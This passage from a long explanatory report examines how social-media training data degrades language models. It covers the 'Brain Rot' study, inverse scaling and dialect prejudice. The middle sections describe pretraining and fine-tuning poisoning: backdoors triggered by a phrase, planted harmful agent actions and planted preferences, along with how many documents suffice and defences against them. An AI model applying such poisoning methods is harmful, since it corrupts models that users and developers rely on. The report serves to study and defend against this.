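The quality definition had weaker effects. Reasoning scores fell from 76.6 to 67.7 and RULER scores from 93.8 to 86.2, but nearly all of this damage disappeared once a fifth of the posts were good ones. The safety risk rose from 61.4 in the original model to 84.4 with the junk posts, and to 83.8 even with the posts GPT-4o-mini had classified as good.

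### Skipped reasoning

When Llama got a science question wrong after training on junk, it had usually given an answer without any reasoning. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the errors by type. Of the 501 wrong answers from the junk-trained model, about 375 contained no reasoning at all, and only 59 contained a factual error. (A model that doesn't explain itself can't make a visible factual error, so the second number is probably too low.)

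Short training texts explain only part of this. A model trained on short posts of any popularity gave 402 wrong answers, about 120 of them with no reasoning. When the posts also had to be popular, roughly three times as many wrong answers had no reasoning.

The researchers also tested length and popularity separately. The table shows how much worse Llama did with junk than with the matching control posts.

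| How they chose junk | Reasoning | Long-context score | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short posts against long ones | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular posts against posts with no engagement | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

The popularity of the posts affected the model's reasoning more than their length did, but length had more effect on its handling of long texts and its safety. The model never sees how many likes a post got, so something in the wording of popular posts must differ. The short, popular posts were angrier than the control posts, more often negative, and had more first-person words such as "I" and "me". But the researchers didn't train on angry and calm posts of equal length and popularity, so they can't say whether anger caused any of the damage.

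They did rule out limited vocabulary and duplicate posts as simpler explanations. The junk posts had about as varied a vocabulary as the control posts and fewer duplicates (5% against 14%).

### How much of the damage comes from viral posts

The first version of the study appeared in October 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the study's finding of "lasting cognitive decline" in Fortune, in *Just like humans, AI can get 'brain rot' from low-quality text*. A more cautious version has the subtitle *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X* and says that the social effects of data "could be" a cause of declining ability. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) describes this version as accepted by the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The project page for *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* still has the earlier wording, in which data quality "is" a cause.

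Some numbers changed too. The project page gives the control model a reasoning score of 74.9, which makes the effect of junk 17.7 points instead of 14.9. The RULER score for the half-junk mixture changed from 86.1 in the first version to 80.0 in the revision. The figures for pure junk didn't change, so they deserve more trust than those for mixtures.

The most useful additions are two more comparison groups. For one, the researchers trained Llama on the same amount of text from C4, the filtered web corpus, and for the other, they trained it on a random sample of tweets.

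| Text used to update Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Long-context score | Safety risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on junk posts lowered the model's reasoning score by 20 points, but training on C4, a dataset of web text, lowered it by 10.6, and random posts did no worse than C4. So about half of the loss came from updating the model in this way on almost any text. Junk lowered the score by 9.4 points more than C4 did. The original control posts did unusually little harm, which made the junk look worse by comparison.

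The pattern is different for long-context ability, where C4 did little harm but random posts caused 17.5 of the 22.9 points lost with junk. The random sample contained few viral posts, because fewer than 3% of posts in the original dataset had more than 500 reactions. Ordinary tweets are therefore enough to damage this ability, probably because most are very short.

The safety risk rose in every group. With Llama 3 8B, training on C4 raised it about half as much as training on junk did. The original model's score was already high at 61.4, perhaps because it had also been through the extra Alpaca training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows a similar effect in two older 7-billion-parameter models, which became easier to trick into harmful answers after training on harmless data, including mathematics problems and computer code.

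Continual pretraining doesn't always do this much harm. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of planted falsehoods, training on clean text for comparison caused only mild changes. The amount of harm depends on the training recipe, and Xing and colleagues used one with no replay.

### Four models and one alarming score

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models overall. Each cell below gives the score after training on control posts, then the score after training on short, popular ones.

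| Model | Reasoning | Long-context score | Safety risk | "Psychopathy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 / 57.2 | 89.7 / 71.0 | 68.0 / 88.8 | 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 / 83.5 | 92.9 / 88.6 | 43.2 / 44.4 | 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 86.4 | 94.1 / 93.3 | 39.0 / 46.4 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 / 31.4 | 67.8 / 47.6 | 71.2 / 88.0 | 4.4 / 12.2 |

The two larger Qwen models each lost about four points on the reasoning test, and Qwen3 4B lost almost nothing on RULER, the long-context test. The smallest Qwen model lost more on RULER than Llama did. All four models got worse on both tests, so the effect is probably real, but its size depends on the model.

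To summarise the four, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of scores within each group. It also includes a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right) \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{junk}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

With four models in each group, the correction is 0.87. For RULER, the averages are 75.1 and 86.1 and the pooled spread s is 17.1, so g is −0.56. Researchers often call that a medium effect, and its size exceeds the study's threshold of 0.3 for a notable effect. But most of the spread comes from comparing a tiny model with much larger ones, so g is a poor guide to how strongly the next model would react. Four models per group is also a small sample.

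The "psychopathy" score drew attention because it rose to 75.7 in Llama. It comes from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes situations and asks the model what it would do. The score measures a pattern of answers, which was unstable in Llama. The original Llama scored 2.2, and training on control posts alone raised that by more than 37 points. With equal parts junk and control posts, the score was 29.4, lower than with no junk. Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 2.6 on any of the engagement-based mixtures. Qwen3 4B started at 21.5 and scored lower after training on any of the posts, including junk. A general claim that viral posts make models psychopathic would therefore rest largely on the Llama results.

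### Attempts at recovery

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the junk-trained Llama. When they asked it to criticise and rewrite its own answers, it made more errors than before. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, after six rounds Llama skipped reasoning about as often as the original model did. But GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model and was supplying some of the reasoning itself.

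Further training only partly repaired the model. The researchers increased the Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, but the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less, which is unsurprising because C4 had also lowered the original model's reasoning score.

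The damage persisted after the attempted repairs, but this doesn't show that it is permanent. Alpaca is a small general-purpose dataset, and a company could repeat its full post-training, which would use far more data. The original update also left out older text, though mixing some in would have been the obvious way to limit the damage.

The learning rate made a large difference. At a tenth of the usual rate, the junk-trained Llama scored 87.6 on RULER instead of 71.0, and the gap between it and the control model shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, the junk-trained model scored 46.3, close to the original model's 47.5 but about four points behind the control model. At ten times the usual rate, even the model trained on control posts scored only 40.3 on RULER, and the junk-trained model scored 11.6.

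The model also learns less from the posts at a low rate. Its loss on the training posts fell from 4.57 to 3.03 at the lowest rate and to 2.20 at the highest, so some of the protection comes from barely updating the model. Xing and colleagues measured the harm from updating but didn't test whether any of the models had learned useful new facts.

### Does a larger model resist the damage?

Xing and colleagues repeated the junk training with Llama 3 70B to check the effect of model size. They reported results only for the science questions, which the model answered without step-by-step reasoning.

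| | Llama 3 8B: original / after junk | Llama 3 70B: original / after junk |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 / 41.6 | 57.8 / 52.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 / 70.2 | 82.4 / 80.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the larger model lost 5.0 points and the smaller one lost 5.9. With 1,172 questions, chance alone can shift the difference between two scores by about two points, so this 0.9-point gap is too small to show that the models differ. On the easier questions, the larger model lost 2.3 points and the smaller one lost 7.5, which suggests that the larger model is somewhat more resistant to the decline.

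The 70-billion-parameter test had no control group. Training the 8B model on the control posts alone lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 1.3 points, so some of the larger model's loss may also come from the update itself. The same learning rate may also have a weaker or stronger effect on a model of a different size.

The two Qwen2.5 models give another comparison, this time with control groups. Junk data lowered the 0.5B model's RULER score by 20.2 points and the 7B model's by only 4.3. It lowered their reasoning scores by 6.7 and 4.5 points. The damage persisted in larger models but didn't clearly grow, and on some tests it shrank. Qwen3 4B was less sensitive to junk data than the larger Qwen2.5 7B, so how a developer trained the original model may matter as much as its size. Qwen3 4B was also built to reason at length before answering, which might make it less likely to skip steps, though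 nobody has tested this.

This only partly fits the results of Mohri and colleagues, who found that their larger models tolerated a lot of junk. They trained the models from scratch on junk and good text together, so the good text kept contributing to the loss. An update that uses only posts has nothing to preserve the model's earlier skills.

Independent researchers do not appear to have published a replication or rebuttal of the Brain Rot study. The most informative next experiment would probably repeat the same update with half the tokens replaced by older text, using models from one family and a control group at every model size.

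### Carrying out an update

A developer who updates a model every month using posts could screen out those with more than 500 reactions. This would remove little data, since such posts made up less than 3% of the tokens in the Twitter dataset. It should help with reasoning but would leave most of the damage to long-context ability. Removing very short posts addresses that damage better but discards about 27% of the tokens. Popular posts may also contain the news that the update is meant to teach, so limiting their share might be wiser than removing them all. Llama trained on 20% junk performed little worse than Llama trained on none.

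The developer should then mix in older text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that even 1% old data clearly reduced forgetting, although switching from English to German required more old data than switching between two English collections. Posts differ enough from web pages that 1% is unlikely to suffice. The half-and-half mix from the monthly updates is a better starting point, with less old text for subjects that change quickly.

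A company updating its own model can take the old text from its original training data, but anyone updating someone else's model has to be more careful. When Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama model a hardware design language, ordinary next-token training on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse. Penalising changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting, whether the text came from the other developer or from the model itself.

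The learning rate should start low and rise only if the model isn't learning enough. No single rate suits every model and training set-up. The rate that worked best in the web experiment by Li, Armandpour and colleagues badly damaged Llama in the Brain Rot study, because the models and set-ups were so different. Replay makes a higher rate safer, and Marek and colleagues used it to teach a model new text quickly without much forgetting.

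A control run uses the same starting model and the same number of tokens and training steps, but different text. One run on random posts and another on older web pages would show how much damage comes from the selection of posts, how much from posts in general and how much from the update itself. Without these runs, a developer could have blamed viral posts for Llama's entire 20-point drop in reasoning score, when training on web pages alone caused more than half of it.

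Finally, the developer should test the original and updated models after the same post-training. Training on raw posts disrupts a model's ability to follow instructions, and without the Alpaca examples the junk-trained Llama scored below 30 on RULER. The tests need to cover reasoning, long documents, harmful requests, and facts from before and after the old cut-off. A lower loss on new posts shows only that the model predicts posts better. If the updated model fails, restoring the old model's saved parameters is safer than trying to repair the damage with more training.

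## Limiting the effect of deliberately planted posts

The water-filter seller with two hundred accounts can get text into a model without any access to the developer's computers. Anyone can write a post on Reddit or edit a Wikipedia article, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and software then collects the text automatically. (Text that someone writes for chatbots to find through live search is a separate problem.)

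To estimate how much planted text would get through, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software behind the Dolma 3 corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

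$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into training. That share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The estimate may be too high, since some sites block automated comments. But a company that trains on its own platform's archive doesn't need to find or extract posts, because it already has them all.

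### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 billion to 260 billion training tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's data. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

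The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The researchers counted it as a success if the perplexity of the model's output rose by 50, and with 250 documents it rose by more than 200 in all four models. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least. With 500, all four were affected to a similar degree.

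The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay the same as in the smallest model. The last row is a calculation for a corpus the size of Grok 4.5's, and nobody has tested that case.

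| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| Not tested | 10 trillion | 0.0000042% | about 208,000 |

When the number of planted posts an attacker needs stays constant as the corpus grows, adding clean text doesn't protect a model. A larger corpus also draws on more websites and accounts, which gives an attacker more places to write. The backdoor was not much stronger in the larger models, but planting it took a smaller share of the corpus, so this problem grows with scale.

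A constant count also makes filtering harder. If someone plants n documents, a filter has to catch at least a fraction 1 − 100/n of them to leave no more than 100. That is 90% of 1,000 documents, 99% of 10,000 and 99.9% of 100,000, however large the corpus is.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The choice of behaviour probably matters too. Clean text hardly ever contains the phrase that triggers the gibberish, so it gives the model almost no examples of normal text following that phrase. Far more of the clean text would contradict a false claim about a well-known subject.

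Graf and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary opinion, a preference for one company over its rival, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They set the amount of planted text as a share of the training tokens, which can be converted into counts. At a share of 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens and moved 11.1 percentage points towards the favoured company. At ten times that share, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 and moved 9.5 points. So the count may matter more than the share for some opinions as well, at least before post-training.

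At thirty tokens per post, 420,000 tokens would fill 14,000 posts, or about 0.004% of one day's posts on X. It is unknown whether thousands of short posts would work as well as 250 long documents.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before any post-training, and they say they have not assessed whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In two smaller tests, they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, then trained the models to answer German questions in English. The switching almost disappeared from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the researchers had planted it through fine-tuning, about 100 corrective examples cut it to below 30% of answers. But this training targeted the choice of language directly, and a developer who doesn't know what someone has planted can't choose the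 correction so well.

Ordinary post-training is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted after post-training, while the one meant to undo safety training did not. One of the three, producing gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were planted. Souly and colleagues planted not many fewer tokens, so their backdoor might also survive post-training.

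Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether planted behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. They used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all trained on 100 billion tokens of data with 0.1% of it planted. After three stages of clean post-training, the most persistent version of the action appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. For a weaker version in the largest model, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.0005% lowered the rate from 20% to 1.4%, with a single training run at each share. The smaller share was still 2,500 documents, so 250 may be far too few for a more complicated behaviour.

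Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for their planted preferences. With 0.1% planted text, all five models shifted by 19 to 21 points before post-training. After post-training, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

The two teams may have got different results because they planted different kinds of behaviour. Clean post-training is unlikely to correct an action if its cue never comes up, but a preference affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes. The seller's rumour is more like a preference. But neither team tested both kinds of behaviour in the same models, and Graf's models were much smaller than the other team's. Both teams used smaller models than Souly's largest, so their results can't show whether the constant count holds above 13 billion parameters.

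### Tainted fine-tuning data

Planted text can also reach post-training, for example if a company trains on conversations with its users. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned ones included 25 to 100 harmful examples. One set trained models to answer harmful requests, another to express a political slant, and a third to write insecure code under certain conditions.

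Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. The researchers regressed each model's change in behaviour on the logarithm of its size, allowing for differences between model families. The coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for insecure code, though the last could be due to chance (p = 0.13). With natural logarithms, a coefficient of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on a scale from 0 to 1.

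Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Google may have made them more robust by training them to imitate another model, or the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to influence. Without Gemma 2, the trend of larger models being more affected was statistically significant on all three datasets, but leaving out a family because of its results weakens the test.

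An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), also found larger models easier to influence within a model family ranging from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues note that in a second experiment from that study, the largest model was the least affected.

These results all concern fine-tuning, and harmful examples made up at least 0.5% of each of Bowen's tainted datasets. Bowen's models all saw the same data, so the experiment isolates the effect of size. In Souly's main comparison, the larger models also saw more clean text.

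### Recording where posts came from

A developer's first defence is to record each post's account, date and source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows that this matters for public datasets that list web addresses without storing the files, because someone can change a file after the dataset's makers have checked it. Developers can detect any such change by comparing the file with a recorded hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the original.

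Harmless edits to a file also change its hash. In LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images, about 175 million no longer closely matched the originals, but the researchers found no sign of an attack in the domains they sampled. Rejecting every changed file would have removed over 40% of the dataset.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, recommends cryptographic signatures and source tracking, but calls preventing data poisoning at scale an open challenge. A signature can prove which account wrote a post, but not whether the post is honest. Source records are more useful once an account turns out to be fake, because a developer can use them to find everything that came from it.

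### Limiting accounts and networks

If the number of planted documents matters, a developer should limit how many any one person can supply. Suppose the filter seller's two hundred accounts each write 70 posts of thirty tokens, for a total of 420,000 tokens. A cap of ten posts per account would reduce that to 60,000. The seller could get back to 420,000 by using 1,400 accounts, so the developer also needs a cap on each network of accounts that share links or post at the same times. The network cap could also exclude posts from a real residents' group whose members all post about the same meeting.

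None of the studies above tested a cap, but one should help whether the effect of planted posts depends on their number or their share of the data, because a cap reduces both. The share did matter in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on examples that carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 tainted examples out of 5,000 passed on the preference as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data would weaken the effect of that kind of planted text, but not of the kind in Souly's study.

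A cap would also reduce the bias towards the small group of users who write most posts. Choosing the number is difficult because the amount of text needed varies so much between behaviours.

### Removing near-copies

Removing duplicates should work better against a campaign when the software compares individual comments rather than whole documents. In Graf's test, removing duplicate documents made no difference to how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a page that was otherwise unique. Comparing comments is easy in an archive that stores each post separately, although reworded posts can still get through.

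Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the less natural kinds of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that filter or change the data, including paraphrasing every example, and none reliably removed the hidden preference. However, their main experiments used only tainted examples, which are much harder to defend against than a few thousand planted posts in a large corpus.

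### Waiting before collection

If developers wait before collecting posts, platforms have time to delete some of the planted campaigns. Wikipedia's editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes how a bad edit made just before a scheduled snapshot can stay in the saved copy permanently. Taking snapshots at random times, or holding back recent edits until editors have checked them, reduces this risk.

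A developer can collect posts immediately, hold them for a few weeks and drop any that the platform has since deleted. How well this would work depends on how quickly the platform finds fake accounts. If it deleted half of a campaign's remaining posts each week, 4,000 posts would fall to 250 after four weeks, but if it never noticed the campaign, the delay would remove none of them. The delay also makes the data less current, which matters most when an update is meant to teach the model about recent events.

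Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new comments as riskier. They suggest that websites require logins and limit how fast people can post. They didn't test any of these measures.

### Testing the trained model

Standard tests can easily miss planted behaviour. On general tests, Hu's 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with planted text and 58.3% without it. Overall loss is no better as a warning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

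$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does Δ. A few hundred documents in a huge corpus would therefore hardly change the overall perplexity, even if they had planted a backdoor.

Tests aimed at particular behaviours work better. Draganov and colleagues sometimes detected the hidden preference by questioning the trained model, though less often when the preference appeared only after a password. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on harmful answers, OpenAI's automated checks disabled the resulting models, but they let through a version of GPT-4o that had learned a strong political slant. A developer using social media data would need to test the model with questions about companies, politicians and local rumours as well as with dangerous requests.

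Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because an attacker must choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. To use that advantage, the developer can train a second, smaller model without a suspicious group of accounts and compare the two models' answers. If the first model recommends the seller's filters and the second doesn't, the developer can remove those accounts' posts and repeat the update from the last clean version.

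## Testing whether errors grow with model size

A developer can test whether a suspicious group of posts caused an error by training a second model without them. Testing whether the error grows with model size requires several models that differ only in size, and few published studies have them. Many compare finished products from different companies, or models whose training text grew along with their parameters.

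### What a sound test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether larger models are more likely to repeat the Eastmere rumour. It trains four models from one family, with 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, on the same posts and for the same number of tokens. It tests each model after pretraining and again after identical post-training. The developer uses some questions to measure ability, such as "Which river does the town's water come from?", and others to measure the error, such as "Does the water contain lead?"

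Without these controls, a test can show a trend that has nothing to do with model size. A small Llama and a large DeepSeek model have different training data, so the rumour may appear more often in one model's data than in the other's. The same problem can arise within a model family, because developers usually train their larger models on more text. A developer who tests only two sizes can't tell a steady rise from a curve that later turns down. If a model doesn't repeat the rumour after post-training, a developer who never tested it beforehand can't tell whether it failed to learn the rumour or learned not to repeat it.

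Ability needs its own score because a model that doesn't understand a question answers more or less at random, and random answers look unbiased. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean either way,

$$\text{measured bias} = a \times b$$

Here a is the share of questions the model understands and b is its lean on those questions. A small model that understands 30% of the questions and has a lean of 0.6 gets a measured bias of 0.18. A larger model that understands 95% and has a smaller lean of 0.5 gets a measured bias of 0.475, more than twice as high.

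### Why a better predictor may repeat more falsehoods

Suppose that 60% of the people who write "If you smash a mirror, you will" finish the sentence with seven years of bad luck, and the rest finish it with something true. As with skewed opinions, the loss is lowest when the model matches those proportions, so training pushes it to give the superstition about 60% of the time. A very small model may not have learned the saying, and may write something vague and true instead.

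The way software picks words can exaggerate the effect. If it always takes the most likely continuation, a falsehood with a probability of 0.6 comes out every time.

But a larger model can also learn that physics textbooks and horoscope pages finish the sentence differently. Its answer then depends on which kind of text the question resembles, and post-training can teach it to answer like the textbook. So the theory predicts that larger models will repeat more falsehoods only when neither the question nor post-training indicates which kind of writer to imitate.

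### TruthfulQA

The best-known test of this idea is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, written to draw out popular misconceptions. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "No comment" counts as true but uninformative. The results below are for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, before any training with human feedback.

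| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The largest model gave the fewest true answers, and this became the standard example of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. But much of the smallest model's lead came from answers that avoided the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Among informative answers, the share that was true barely changed with size (20%, 22%, 20% and 19% from the smallest model to the largest), so larger models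 gave more false answers mainly because they answered more questions.

No improvement is still a poor result for a model 500 times larger. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models answered those questions more truthfully. Their greater ability to answer trivia did not make them more truthful on questions about misconceptions.

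The researchers chose questions in a way that disadvantaged the largest model. They dropped questions that the 175-billion-parameter model consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them. On the untested questions, that model did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter one (average truth scores of 0.284 and 0.258), but worse than the two smallest. The share of true answers from GPT-Neo/J, a model family that was not used to select the questions, fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

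The result most relevant to social media comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages chosen through Reddit links. Between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the share of its answers that were true fell from 35.4% to 29.3%, but the share that were both true and informative, which is the measure most users would care about, rose from 12.4% to 20.8%.

A prompt that encouraged the largest GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of true answers to 58.1%, but only 21.4% of all its answers were both true and informative. For the human participant, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

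Later models, including an early Anthropic model, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher, began to improve with size at the larger end on a multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic had post-trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a request for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the same model got worse with size, which is close to the before-and-after comparison that a sound test needs. But improvement across the later models was slow. A straight-line projection gave an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%, although the researchers expected faster progress in practice.

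### The Inverse Scaling Prize

To look for more cases, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000 (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They received 99 entries and gave eleven of them third prizes of $5,000 each. None won a higher prize, partly because many of the tasks on which larger models did worse didn't demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

The organisers attributed only one of the eleven tasks to models imitating human mistakes. It tested a rule of logic that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. Small models accepted the conclusion nearly every time, and larger ones nearly always rejected it. But "yes" was the right answer to every question, so a small model that always said yes scored 100% without understanding the logic. GPT-4, released later, also scored close to 100%.

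Four other tasks tested models on instructions that conflicted with habits from their training text. One required models to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", and even GPT-4 did worse than chance. Another required models to copy sentences containing small mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and the problem was worse in two model families trained to follow instructions than in related models without that training. Larger models also memorise more of their training text, especially duplicates, so the worry with social media data is a slogan or rumour that thousands of accounts repeat word for word.

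McKenzie and colleagues also collected earlier results on offensive text. The largest versions of GPT-3 wrote the most toxic text, and larger models showed more social bias on questions whose wording didn't settle the answer. Both results fit the idea that models that are better at predicting text are also better at predicting toxic and biased text.

### Curves that turn back up

Testing a larger model changed the trend on several of the prize tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried all eleven on Google's PaLM at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Performance still fell steadily on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout.

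They suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that looks similar. For example, when the question is what a beagle is *not*, a small model answers at random. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but misses the "not", so it wrongly picks "dog". A large enough model also takes the "not" into account and answers correctly. If that is right, a developer who tests only small and medium models will see accuracy fall with size and wrongly predict that larger models will do even worse.

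Recovery isn't always complete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks. The smallest PaLM was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the computing power used for the largest implies about 780 billion, so the smallest model's scores reflect less training as well as fewer parameters. One prize task showed the opposite pattern, with models getting better at ignoring commands hidden in a text, then worse as they became better at following commands.

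Prompting changed the curves as much as model size did. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the curves for the four remaining tasks became flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed its reasoning, performance on four tasks rose with size. Current models routinely reason before they answer, so they probably perform better than the older curves suggest.

None of this gives a good estimate of how often a 2026 model repeats misconceptions. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been online since 2021, and a model trained on them can score well without being any better at rejecting a new rumour. A fresh test would use falsehoods that began to spread shortly before the training cut-off, along with matched questions about ordinary facts from the same weeks.

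### Prejudice against a dialect

Research on dialect comes closer to a sound test, and much of it uses tweets. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of them in Standard American English. Their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later appeared in *Nature*. They placed each text in a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". They repeated the test with unpaired tweets.

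For the paired tweets, the score for a word x is the average log ratio of its two probabilities:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in Standard American English})}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first version of a tweet and 0.001 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

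The words the models most strongly linked to African American English were almost all negative. For GPT-4, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top words included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". The researchers call prejudice about the dialect covert and prejudice about the named group overt. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time.

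Within each of the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, the models had the same design and training data and differed only in size. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English, but they showed more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. These results measure ability and error separately, unlike TruthfulQA's headline figures. The main limitation is that the largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and none of the three families had post-training with human feedback.

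Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of covert associations stayed at about −1.1, and the small change could be due to chance. This comparison shows only that covert prejudice didn't improve, although the paper's discussion describes models trained with human feedback as more covertly prejudiced. The two models may also differ in more than human feedback, because they were separate product releases.

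### Newer tests of dialect

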